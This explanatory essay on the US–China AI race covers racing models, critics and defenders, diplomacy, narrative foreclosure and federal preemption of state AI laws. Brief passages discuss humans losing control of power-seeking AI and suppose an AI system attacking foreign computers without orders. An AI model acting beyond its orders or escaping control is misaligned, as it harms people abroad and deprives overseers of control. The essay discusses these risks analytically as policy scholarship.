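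| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. If every team's capability is known, the strongest team can be only as careful as its lead over the second team allows if it is to win. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so a fully hostile leader (enmity of 1) that is ahead by 0.25 accepts a 75 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could take every precaution and still win.

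The results have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race slightly safer. With μ, the relative importance of capability, at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. When capability and enmity are both low, the race can also be safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own.

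Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them and steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks. They acknowledge that secrecy, which reduces the danger in the model, makes trust harder to build and agreements harder to reach. The teams in the basic model cannot negotiate or inspect each other. The paper's results come from equations, so they show how a race could become reckless but do not measure how reckless any real developer is.

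Both supporters and critics of racing can use the model. If China is only a few months behind, American developers have less room for caution than they would with a one-year lead. Supporters will conclude that the United States should increase its lead. Critics will reply that this works only if China does not speed up in response, and that the closest competitors of a leading American company are often American too.

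### The critics' warnings

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) examined the dangers of race rhetoric separately from those of an actual race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, since research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had announced its ambition to lead. They worried that developers would neglect safety and that the risk of conflict would rise, and they looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage countries to cooperate.

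By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was making the bolder claim, in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a line Rendall and colleagues quote. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he also argued that governments need a shared understanding of the stakes, because without one both agreements and deterrence would be less stable, whether or not superintelligence is near.

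One fear is that talk of an AI race will help bring one about. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is only one remark, but it suggests how the fear could come true, since advocates of caution in each country lose arguments when the other country appears to be racing.

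Critics also question the motives of those who say AI is a race that must be won. Palantir and Scale AI, which urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, both won large defence contracts. Transformer acknowledges that some of the people making the argument sincerely believe it.

Rendall and colleagues published the fullest case against racing in October 2026, arguing that the United States might lose the race, that racing could start a war, and that humans could lose control of AI. The first argument is the weakest, because a country can also fall behind by staying out of the race. It counts against racing only if American racing provokes a rival that would otherwise have moved more slowly.

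Rendall and colleagues make a stronger argument about war. Governments can count missiles, but they cannot easily measure AI, so each side may believe it would win. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. If leaders feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, they might attack first. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt this, since many leaders dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But they note that President Kennedy risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims.

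Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reached a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*. They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments put survival first. Anyone who argues for racing on these grounds must expect the rival to see the same advantage and fear for its own survival.

Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the new danger. A race would leave researchers less time to learn how to make AI pursue the goals its designers intend, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together on the problem. They do not claim that disaster is certain, and they quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to humanity's survival or that it poses none. That leaves a wide range of possible values for *p*,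 both above and below one in eight.

### What defenders can reply

Defenders of racing can argue that the United States and China are rivals, that a lead in AI has military value, and that neither can simply trust the other to hold back. This argument does not depend on the race having a finish line or on China rushing to build AGI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who criticise the race narrative, still call competition between the United States and China inevitable for now. Wang told a congressional subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into warfare fastest and most effectively will win. Dario Amodei has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. He wants a group of allied democracies to develop AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from their rivals.

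*China won't win the AI race* argues that, if countries cannot coordinate, someone who expects AI to bring gradual economic, military and industrial gains but no decisive advantage might have even more reason to race. Its author calls such racing "tremendously regretful" and wants people to find a way out of it. On this view, China's emphasis on applying AI is not reassuring, because armies benefit from a technology only when they and the economy behind them can use it well, as the slow spread of electricity through armed forces suggests.

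The argument about trust has some historical support, since the Soviet Union helped to draft the ban on biological weapons and then broke it on a huge scale. The argument is also stronger if losing would be very bad. In the game above, a government that holds back while its rival races gets 0 if there is no disaster. If it considers domination by the rival as bad as the disaster itself, that 0 becomes −4. With a 20 per cent chance of disaster, the government then needs to be 87 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself, instead of 57 per cent.

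Some defenders also argue that racing can make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could spend part of its lead on safety work at the critical moment. *Racing to the Precipice* similarly finds that a team far ahead has room to be careful. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumes China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They doubt that the present administration would do so, and add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

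The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She thinks the period before AGI arrives may be the most dangerous, because governments will not know who is ahead. If so, slower development could prolong the danger. But faster development would also leave governments less time to prepare for what follows, and they might still misjudge each other's strength after AGI arrives.

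Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that supporters of racing underestimate its risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives. The supporters' arguments about rivalry and trust justify measures such as military research, protection against spies and perhaps limits on chip sales. To justify building AGI as fast as possible, or abandoning safety rules to do it, supporters would also have to show that a lead would last and that the risk of disaster is small.

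### The talks of September 2026

The two governments have started to talk about AI while they compete over it. According to Transformer, the Wall Street Journal reported earlier in 2026 that they were considering official discussions led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

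On 25 September, after Trump's summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Chinese officials called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The different names may mean little, because Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. They would matter if the two sides came to discuss different things, such as machines more capable than any human for the Americans and factory software for the Chinese.

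The governments planned a further exchange by November, the month of Trump's speech in Shenzhen.

A channel for governments to report AI incidents to each other could reduce the danger of war even if their rivalry continues. If an AI system attacked foreign computers without orders, its government could tell the other side before anyone mistook the attack for an act of war. Regular talks might also give each government more confidence in the other, although neither measure limits how fast anyone develops AI. An agreement to slow down would need a way to check that both sides kept to it.

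Sharing safety research requires much less trust. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. For a similar reason, the United States gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

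## How a story can close off a choice

A conference participant in Shanghai said that American talk of a race made it hard to argue for safety measures in China. This may be an example of foreclosure, in which an option drops out of serious consideration without anyone weighing and rejecting it. To show that a story foreclosed an option, critics have to show that someone could have taken it, that the people who could have taken it did not seriously consider it and had not already weighed and rejected it, and that they would have considered it if they had not believed the story.

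Losing an argument or a vote does not meet this definition. President Truman read his advisers' case against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and 1950 and overruled them. The countries that opposed postponing the United Nations' debate on cloning lost by 80 votes to 79, but every delegate knew what the alternative was. Physical and economic limits do not meet the definition either. Nobody in antiquity gave up the choice to build steam-powered factories, because nobody could cast the cylinders, and an airline that cannot sell enough tickets to pay for its fuel has little choice but to stop flying. The remark in Shanghai fits a lost argument at least as well as foreclosure, since people who find it hard to argue for safety measures are still arguing for them.

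The best sign that a story has closed off a choice is that an option is missing from the agenda but reappears when someone describes the same facts differently. Suppose a city sets up pairs of citizens' panels on AI tutors in schools and gives every panel the same evidence about costs and results. In each pair, the organisers ask one panel how schools should prepare for AI tutors, and the other what, if anything, schools should do about them. If the second panel usually discusses doing without the tutors and the first hardly ever does, the wording of the first question has probably removed the option. If neither panel raises it, perhaps nobody wants it.

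Real cases are rarely so clear, because the facts and the way people talk about them tend to change together. American school districts began to ban smartphones after evidence of harm to teenagers emerged, so the evidence may explain the bans just as well as a change in how people talked about phones would.

### Executives who point to technology

In 1992 the communication scholar Stanley Deetz used the term discursive closure for ways of talking that suppress a conflict before people can discuss it openly. Leonardi and Jackson (2004), in *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers*, applied the idea to two American mergers. In the first, Qwest, a five-year-old company that was laying fibre-optic cable around the world, bought US West, a telephone company with 25 million customers and a history of more than 120 years. In the second, the internet provider AOL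 bought the media group Time Warner. Leonardi and Jackson searched nearly 250 newspaper articles from 1998 to 2002, as well as speeches and press releases, for three themes: technology changes society by itself, its course is inevitable, and progress is good.

Executives at both companies relied on all three. A Qwest board member said of fibre optics, "We can't do anything to change it." The heads of AOL and Time Warner argued that televisions, telephones and computers were already turning into one device, so it made sense for the companies behind them to combine. Leonardi and Jackson find this argument curious because the executives claimed that the devices would converge anyway, but also that a merged company had to help.

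They matched the executives' statements to six techniques that Deetz had described:

| Technique | How it removes a question | Example from the mergers |
|---|---|---|
| Disqualification | Only some people get a hearing | Newspapers carried the views of senior executives, not of US West's ordinary staff |
| Naturalisation | People treat something humans made as part of nature | Executives spoke of the internet as one thing that grew by itself |
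| Neutralisation | People treat a choice about values as if no values were involved | Executives called the convergence of devices inevitable, which left no room to discuss consumer choice |
| Topical avoidance | Speakers stay away from awkward subjects | Qwest's executives did not mention US West's poor reputation for service |
| Legitimation | Speakers appeal to a value that most people share | Executives tied the mergers to progress instead of defending the merits of each deal |
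| Pacification | Speakers take up an objection but turn to something nobody can change | Executives answered worries about competition by talking about unstoppable technological change |

This is good evidence that executives used the technique, but not that it worked. Analysts attacked the Qwest deal because the two companies had incompatible technologies and cultures. Jeff Chester of the Center for Media Education, an advocacy group, compared the AOL deal to control of the railways a century earlier. The Federal Trade Commission approved that deal only after the companies agreed to open their cable lines to rival internet providers. Leonardi and Jackson did not study how regulators, shareholders or readers responded, or compare these mergers with mergers that executives justified differently.

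They did find that executives kept telling the same story while the telecommunications industry was collapsing around them, and that their successors then attacked the excitement over the internet. *Technological Grounding* (2009) returned to the US West merger and argued that powerful people there used the company's core technology to justify changes in its culture. US West was known for its loyalty to employees, while Qwest had one of the highest staff turnover rates in the industry. Fibre-optic cable does not determine which of these cultures a merged company should adopt, so the talk of technology did hide a choice here, at least from anyone who believed it.

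### Promises, money and lock-in

People who believe a prediction may invest in it, which makes it more likely to come true. The Dutch scholar Harro van Lente described this process in 1993. Researchers promise that a technology will do something valuable, and that promise persuades funders to pay them. The researchers then have to deliver, while suppliers and rivals begin to plan for the technology. Eventually, abandoning the project looks like failing in a duty, although it began as one option among several. In 2006 Mads Borup and three colleagues, including van Lente, reviewed research on such expectations and concluded that they attract investment, guide people's work and clarify their duties.

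The computer chip industry is a familiar example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chip makers and their suppliers planned their research around the forecast, and each had to keep up because it expected the others to. Their belief helped the forecast come true, but it could not have done so if smaller components had been physically impossible. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports that Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach see a similar cycle in national AI strategies. Once governments have invested, they need returns and have to keep the promises that justified the spending.

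Funders can still withdraw their support for AI, as they did more than once in the twentieth century, in periods known as AI winters, after researchers had failed to deliver. Customers can refuse as well. Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, points out that glasses with built-in cameras have already failed once in the market and could fail again. She argues that an executive who predicts a great future for his product is really selling it, and that customers who believe him make the prediction come true, which she calls "obeying in advance". She also wants people to ask what the AI race is for, instead of answering the industry's questions, such as who will win it. She wants a different kind of AI, which respects people's autonomy and does not depend on surveillance, rather than a slowdown.

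Véliz also sees alarming predictions as attempts to scare people into giving executives more power. Her argument fits those predictions less well, because people who believe that AI may destroy humanity may act to prevent it, whereas people who believe that a new gadget will be everywhere buy it.

After people spend enough on one option, switching to another can become too expensive, which economists call lock-in. David Collingridge described the dilemma this creates in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet tell what harm it will do. By the time they can tell, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and costly.

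For example, a hypothetical hospital can install either of two AI systems for 10 million dollars. System A would bring benefits worth 15 million. System B, whose decisions doctors can check more easily, would bring 18 million, so the hospital should choose B. But if it has already installed A, switching means paying another 10 million to gain 3 million, so it should keep A. B would now have to bring more than 25 million to justify the switch. The obstacle is the cost of installing B, not the money already spent on A, which the hospital cannot recover either way.

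A hospital that keeps A for this reason faces a real economic limit, so its decision is not foreclosure. Foreclosure may have happened earlier if managers bought A because a salesperson told them that every hospital would soon have it, and they never looked at B. A claim of inevitability can therefore close off a choice even if people stop believing it once they have spent the money. By then, describing the situation differently will not make switching to B worthwhile. Researchers who look for foreclosure after the money is spent could miss it.

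Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can correct cheaply. If the hospital had signed a contract that cut the cost of switching to 1 million, it could move to B and gain a net 2 million. Lock-in is also seldom permanent. Governments phased out leaded petrol and CFCs, for example.

### The law that always lags

Sheila Jasanoff, one of the scholars who introduced the term sociotechnical imaginary, has also criticised the "law-lag" narrative, in which technology races ahead and legislators struggle to catch up. Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm apply her criticism to AI in *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023). Someone who accepts the story will probably conclude that legislators have to hurry and must learn about AI from the companies that build it. The story leaves out whether the state should have helped to build AI, and for what purpose, because it begins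 after the technology has arrived.

Doezema and Frahm reply that governments have been promoting AI for years. Governments have published national AI strategies since at least 2017, and Britain offers tax breaks to AI companies. In May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven AI research institutes. Companies also helped governments write ethical guidelines for AI. At least 26 of the 52 members of the European Union's expert group on AI had ties to large technology companies.

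Their history is a useful correction, but they go too far when they call ChatGPT the offspring of policymakers. The 140 million dollars is about 1 per cent of what Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. A government can also pay for research and still be slow to regulate the results. The European Commission's first draft of its AI Act, in 2021, did not cover general-purpose systems like ChatGPT, and European legislators moved to include them later. Doezema and Frahm attribute the omission partly to lobbying by large technology companies. If they are right, the law was late because people chose to leave a gap in it. The law does not always lag, either. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023 under privacy rules already in force.

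### Warming to what seems certain

People may also give up an option by deciding that they never wanted it much. Psychologists call this rationalisation. None of the experiments described here was about AI.

For *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) surveyed 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each person read one of five invented expert forecasts, which ranged from Al Gore winning by 51 to 43 per cent to George W. Bush winning by the same margin, and then rated from 1 to 9 how desirable each man's presidency would be.

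Republicans liked Bush less when he seemed likely to lose, and they liked Gore more when he seemed likely to win. Democrats also liked Gore less as his chances fell. They liked Bush more as his chances rose, but this effect was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern.

In a second experiment, Kay and his co-authors told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a very large or a small increase or cut in tuition fees. The more likely a large change was, the more desirable the students rated it, even when it was an increase. The likelihood of a small change made no difference to their ratings. Students still preferred a cut to an increase at every level of likelihood, so they had become less unhappy about paying more but still did not want to.

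Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, tried to explain why people sometimes resist a restriction instead of rationalizing it. They told 76 students that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. One group read nothing more. A second group read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and a third that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for the change, which they probably would. Students told the change was certain favoured lower limits more than the first group did. Those told it was only probable favoured them less, though this difference was just short of statistical significance. Both effects came mainly from students who drove a lot.

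A larger experiment tested how 258 Americans reacted to a ban on using a phone while driving. People who read that the ban would definitely take effect in the United States said using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them. Those who read that officials might still vote it down said it mattered more, even when they read that the chance was quite small. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India.

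If people respond to AI in the same way, saying that it will replace most office workers whatever anyone does may make listeners more accepting. Saying that this will probably happen under present incentives is easier to defend but may make them resist. People who want acceptance have a reason to make the bolder claim, but listeners also have to believe it, and they may not. When Kay and his co-authors asked other students how likely the fee changes seemed, the average answer on a nine-point scale was about 4.3 for the 20 per cent forecast and only 6 for the 80 per cent forecast.

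Later research suggests that attention and timing matter too. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favourably to a restrictive policy when nobody had drawn their attention to the restriction. *Inaugurating Rationalization* reports three field studies, one of them on San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles, in which people rationalised a change more once it had taken effect. This pattern fits Collingridge's dilemma, since opposition would weaken at about the time reversal becomes expensive.

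Other psychologists have had trouble reproducing related findings. Kay and his co-authors drew partly on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people change their attitudes to reduce the discomfort of inconsistency. A replication with nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories raised doubts about a main method for studying dissonance, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Researchers in Japan also failed in 2026 to reproduce a 2005 study by Kay and others on how people justify the social system, according to FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*. Neither team repeated the experiments on elections, fees or driving, but their results are a reason to be cautious about small studies in the same field.

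Even a strong effect would not mean that a choice had been closed off. These experiments measured how much people liked an outcome or valued a freedom, not which alternatives they could think of. For example, a student who minds a fee increase a little less may still sign a petition against it.

### Three camps that say "unless"

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that the AI industry's opponents also hide choices, an accusation critics usually make against the industry. They compared one text from each of three camps. A text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, represented those who warn that AI could wipe out humanity. Marc Andreessen's manifesto represented those who want to speed AI up. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works with marginalised communities, represented scholars who study the harm AI does now.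 The comparison covered what future each text describes, who gains and loses in it, how much people can change it, and what part technology plays.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the camp's own remedy. MIRI predicts catastrophe unless governments agree on a way to switch off the development of superintelligence. Andreessen expects prosperity only from free markets and technology. DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequalities unless communities take power over research. In their view, each camp narrows the debate to a choice between its preferred option and disaster. Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend a more pragmatic approach, in which governments run small trials, record the harm AI actually does and revise their rules as they learn.

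The word "unless" weakens this conclusion, because it makes MIRI's warning depend on what governments decide, so the warning is not a claim of inevitability. A doctor who tells a patient that he will die without an operation is likewise not saying that his death is inevitable. MIRI also asks for an international halt, the option that talk of unstoppable AI tends to remove from consideration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers, describes how governments could track AI chips, which would be pointless if nobody could stop AI. In 2023, some 30,000 people signed an open letter demanding a six-month pause on systems beyond GPT-4, which brought the idea of slowing down to a wide public. DAIR defends the right not to build a technology at all.

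Oldenburg and Papyshev have a stronger case if the claim is only that an advocate who presents two possible futures may hide the ones in between. People told they must choose between a global halt and extinction may not think about licensing, limits on particular uses or safer designs. But this forecloses those measures only if nobody has weighed them. An advocate who explains why licensing would be too weak has made an argument that others can answer. Similarly, Andreessen does not keep slowing AI off the agenda, since he spends much of his manifesto attacking it.

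The comparison uses only one text from each camp, so it cannot show what most people in a camp think. Oldenburg and Papyshev call it a snapshot and say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers. They also use "determinism" very broadly. They find a "subtle determinism" in the EU's AI Act because it sorts AI systems into risk classes in advance, though almost any safety rule involves some such sorting. Their own proposal may also narrow the options, because a government that waits for evidence of harm will find it hard to consider stopping a system whose first serious failure might leave no chance to correct it. They acknowledge this objection and reply that officials can treat such scenarios as hypotheses to test, and that most AI failures so far have been gradual and visible.

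### Predictions that lead to regulation

Many people who believe powerful AI is coming want to regulate it for that reason. In April 2023 members of the European Parliament declared that AI was advancing faster and less predictably than policymakers had anticipated, and called for significant political attention. Doezema and Frahm cite the declaration as an example of the law-lag story, but the parliamentarians used the story to demand action. Dario Amodei likewise expects AI to become extremely powerful soon, and he wants a law that would slow every firm.

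Talk of inevitability does not stop people who take part in lawmaking from disagreeing, either. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2023 study by Onur Bakiner of 302 responses to the draft AI Act. He found that groups disagreed about how far the law can or should guide technology, which would be unlikely if they all thought its course was settled. But people who send comments to the European Commission already care about the subject, so the study leaves out anyone who heard that AI is inevitable and concluded that they need not comment.

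A prediction can also open one choice while closing another. The parliamentarians wanted to steer powerful AI and the signatories of the pause letter wanted time to prepare rules for it, which put control and speed on the agenda. Neither demand directly raised the question of whether to have such systems at all. An official who hears that AI will do most clerical work by 2030 may draft a generous law on redundancy pay and never ask whether the government should replace its own clerks.

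## The race argument in laws and policy decisions

Officials who write laws usually leave records of their drafts, votes and stated reasons. These records are a better place to look for effects of the race narrative than essays or experiments, although officials can give one reason in public and act on another.

### The Regulation Sacrifice

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, examines how people use the AI race to argue against rules. Abiri's term "Regulation Sacrifice" refers to the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any safety rule could, so the government should put off rules until its lead is secure.

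His American evidence comes mostly from what politicians and companies said. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, announcing a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", said that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. That March, OpenAI responded to the Trump administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan by saying that state laws could weaken national security. Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. But race talk doesn't always lead to deregulation. In his farewell address, President Joe Biden said that America must lead China in AI and that AI needed safeguards.

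For China, Abiri cites President Xi Jinping, who in April 2025 called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips. When Chinese regulators finished their rules for generative AI in July 2023, they dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft but kept security assessments and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". Abiri acknowledges that the evidence about motives is circumstantial because Beijing debates policy in private. He also reports that Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, waited about six months for its security assessment, which suggests that the government has not sacrificed regulation. China seems to keep the rules that serve political control and trim the ones that slow firms down.

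Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if three things are true. The first is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. He disputes this using results from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, although American companies attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2024. These figures show that money doesn't guarantee a lead. They don't show that the gap will disappear, and it was still substantial in September 2026.

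The second is that rules slow developers down a lot. Abiri's evidence against this is mixed. Firms that tried out products under the supervision of Britain's financial regulator reached the market 40 per cent faster than firms that used the usual approval process, but the regulator chose the firms and may have picked strong ones. The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and let companies pay fees towards it. That shows that a well-funded regulator works faster, but not that companies would be as slow without one. Abiri also cites, as evidence about AI, a survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors said clear rules were the main thing that would help the market for digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, grow. He concedes that badly designed rules can be expensive, and estimates that the banking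 law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis cost banks more than $50 billion a year.

How much a rule hurts a developer in a race depends on how long it delays them. Suppose an American company is 13 weeks ahead of its closest Chinese rival. A two-week safety test would leave it 11 weeks ahead, while a licence that takes 17 weeks to obtain would put it four weeks behind. A duty to report an accident within 15 days takes some staff time but doesn't delay the next model. So the race argument has some force against licensing but almost none against reporting.

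The last assumption is that a country is safer if it gets ahead without safeguards. Abiri argues that when both powers abandon their rules for fear of each other, both become less safe, because powerful AI soon spreads to rivals and criminals, and a country without safeguards has less to protect it. In the near term he worries about disinformation, which governments could limit by requiring labels on synthetic images. Within a few years, he fears, AI could help people make biological weapons, though requiring companies to screen DNA orders would make this harder. Later, competing governments might deploy systems that nobody can control.

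This argument works best for measures that protect a country whatever its rival does. Screening DNA orders in the United States makes an attack on Americans harder even if China screens nothing. It works less well for limits on building powerful models, because a country that adopts them alone slows only itself. Abiri also says that a precautionary system of rules would have few downsides if AGI never arrived, but rules that delayed useful medicines would have a serious one. Few people hold the Regulation Sacrifice in the extreme form he attacks. Google, for instance, asked for a national framework rather than no rules. He also writes that the parameters of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but the article he cites is about the March 2023 leak of the first LLaMA model, and Meta released Llama 3 for anyone to download.

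### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Lawyers call it pre-emption when a national law or order bars states from making their own rules on a subject. Supporters said a patchwork of state laws was holding back American firms in their competition with China, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

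Senate rules keep most measures that don't affect the budget out of such bills, so Cruz tied his version to federal money. States that enforced AI laws would have risked losing funds for AI infrastructure and broadband. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) explained that this might have halted enforcement of Tennessee's laws on deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of people) and on AI in education.

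Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed the ban, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban that exempted some state laws, but then withdrew, Axios reported in *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Senators could therefore choose between a ten-year ban, a five-year ban with exemptions, and no ban. On 1 July they voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

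Opponents of the moratorium seldom disputed that there was a race. Republicans who broke with their colleagues warned of deepfakes, lost jobs and federal interference with the states, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Blackburn said the moratorium could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", in a statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with her, used the race argument against the moratorium. She said the vote would let Congress write a framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

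Supporters of the moratorium kept making the race argument after they lost the vote. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, told StateScoop that America could not win a "global race" if states held back its companies. According to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, Cruz listed China among those who had "hated the moratorium". He left out the Republican governors and attorneys general who opposed it, and he had voted to remove it himself.

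The vote shows that the race argument could fail even when a committee chairman and prominent technology executives supported the ban. The margin overstates the opposition, however. Trump wanted to sign the whole budget bill by 4 July, so once the compromise collapsed, even senators who liked the ban had a reason to drop it.

### The plan and the order

Three weeks later the administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, under the heading "Winning the Race". The plan called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether state or federal (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It proposed keeping federal AI funds from states with burdensome AI rules, but also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws" (Axios, *White House releases AI action plan*, 2025). It told the government's budget office to work with agencies so that they would consider a state's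 AI rules when awarding money, and suggested that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether such rules got in the way of its work (IAPP, *White House unveils AI Action Plan*). This revived part of the idea that the Senate had just rejected, in a weaker form that needed no vote.

On 11 December 2025 Trump went further in the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that to win, companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He complained that state laws differ from one another, which is hard on start-ups, that some force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate business beyond the state's borders. Someone could make these complaints without believing in a race, but Trump used the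 race to explain why he was acting before Congress did.

He ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the most onerous of those laws. States with laws on the list would lose part of their broadband funding. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres or the state governments' own use of AI.

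A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal rules. By the end of November 2026 the administration had neither, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The White House published a legislative framework in March. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's AI Act, which deals with discrimination by automated systems. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no such power.

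Pressure on the states may have achieved more. Trump's order had singled out Colorado's act, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the act. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker one that, according to EPIC, dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits can't be the whole explanation, since Colorado had already postponed the act in August 2025, before Trump signed the order.

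In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed that the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. This shows that the White House could put pressure on its own party, but not that Utah's senators accepted the race argument. Fiefia still won his Republican primary in June, beating a sitting state senator with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

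### From a freeze to a floor

In June 2026, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It proposed freezing state laws on AI development for three years, less than a third of the period the House approved in 2025. In exchange, auditors would examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

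House Democrats rejected a bipartisan AI draft proposing a three-year preemption of state laws within hours of its release. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). About 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption.

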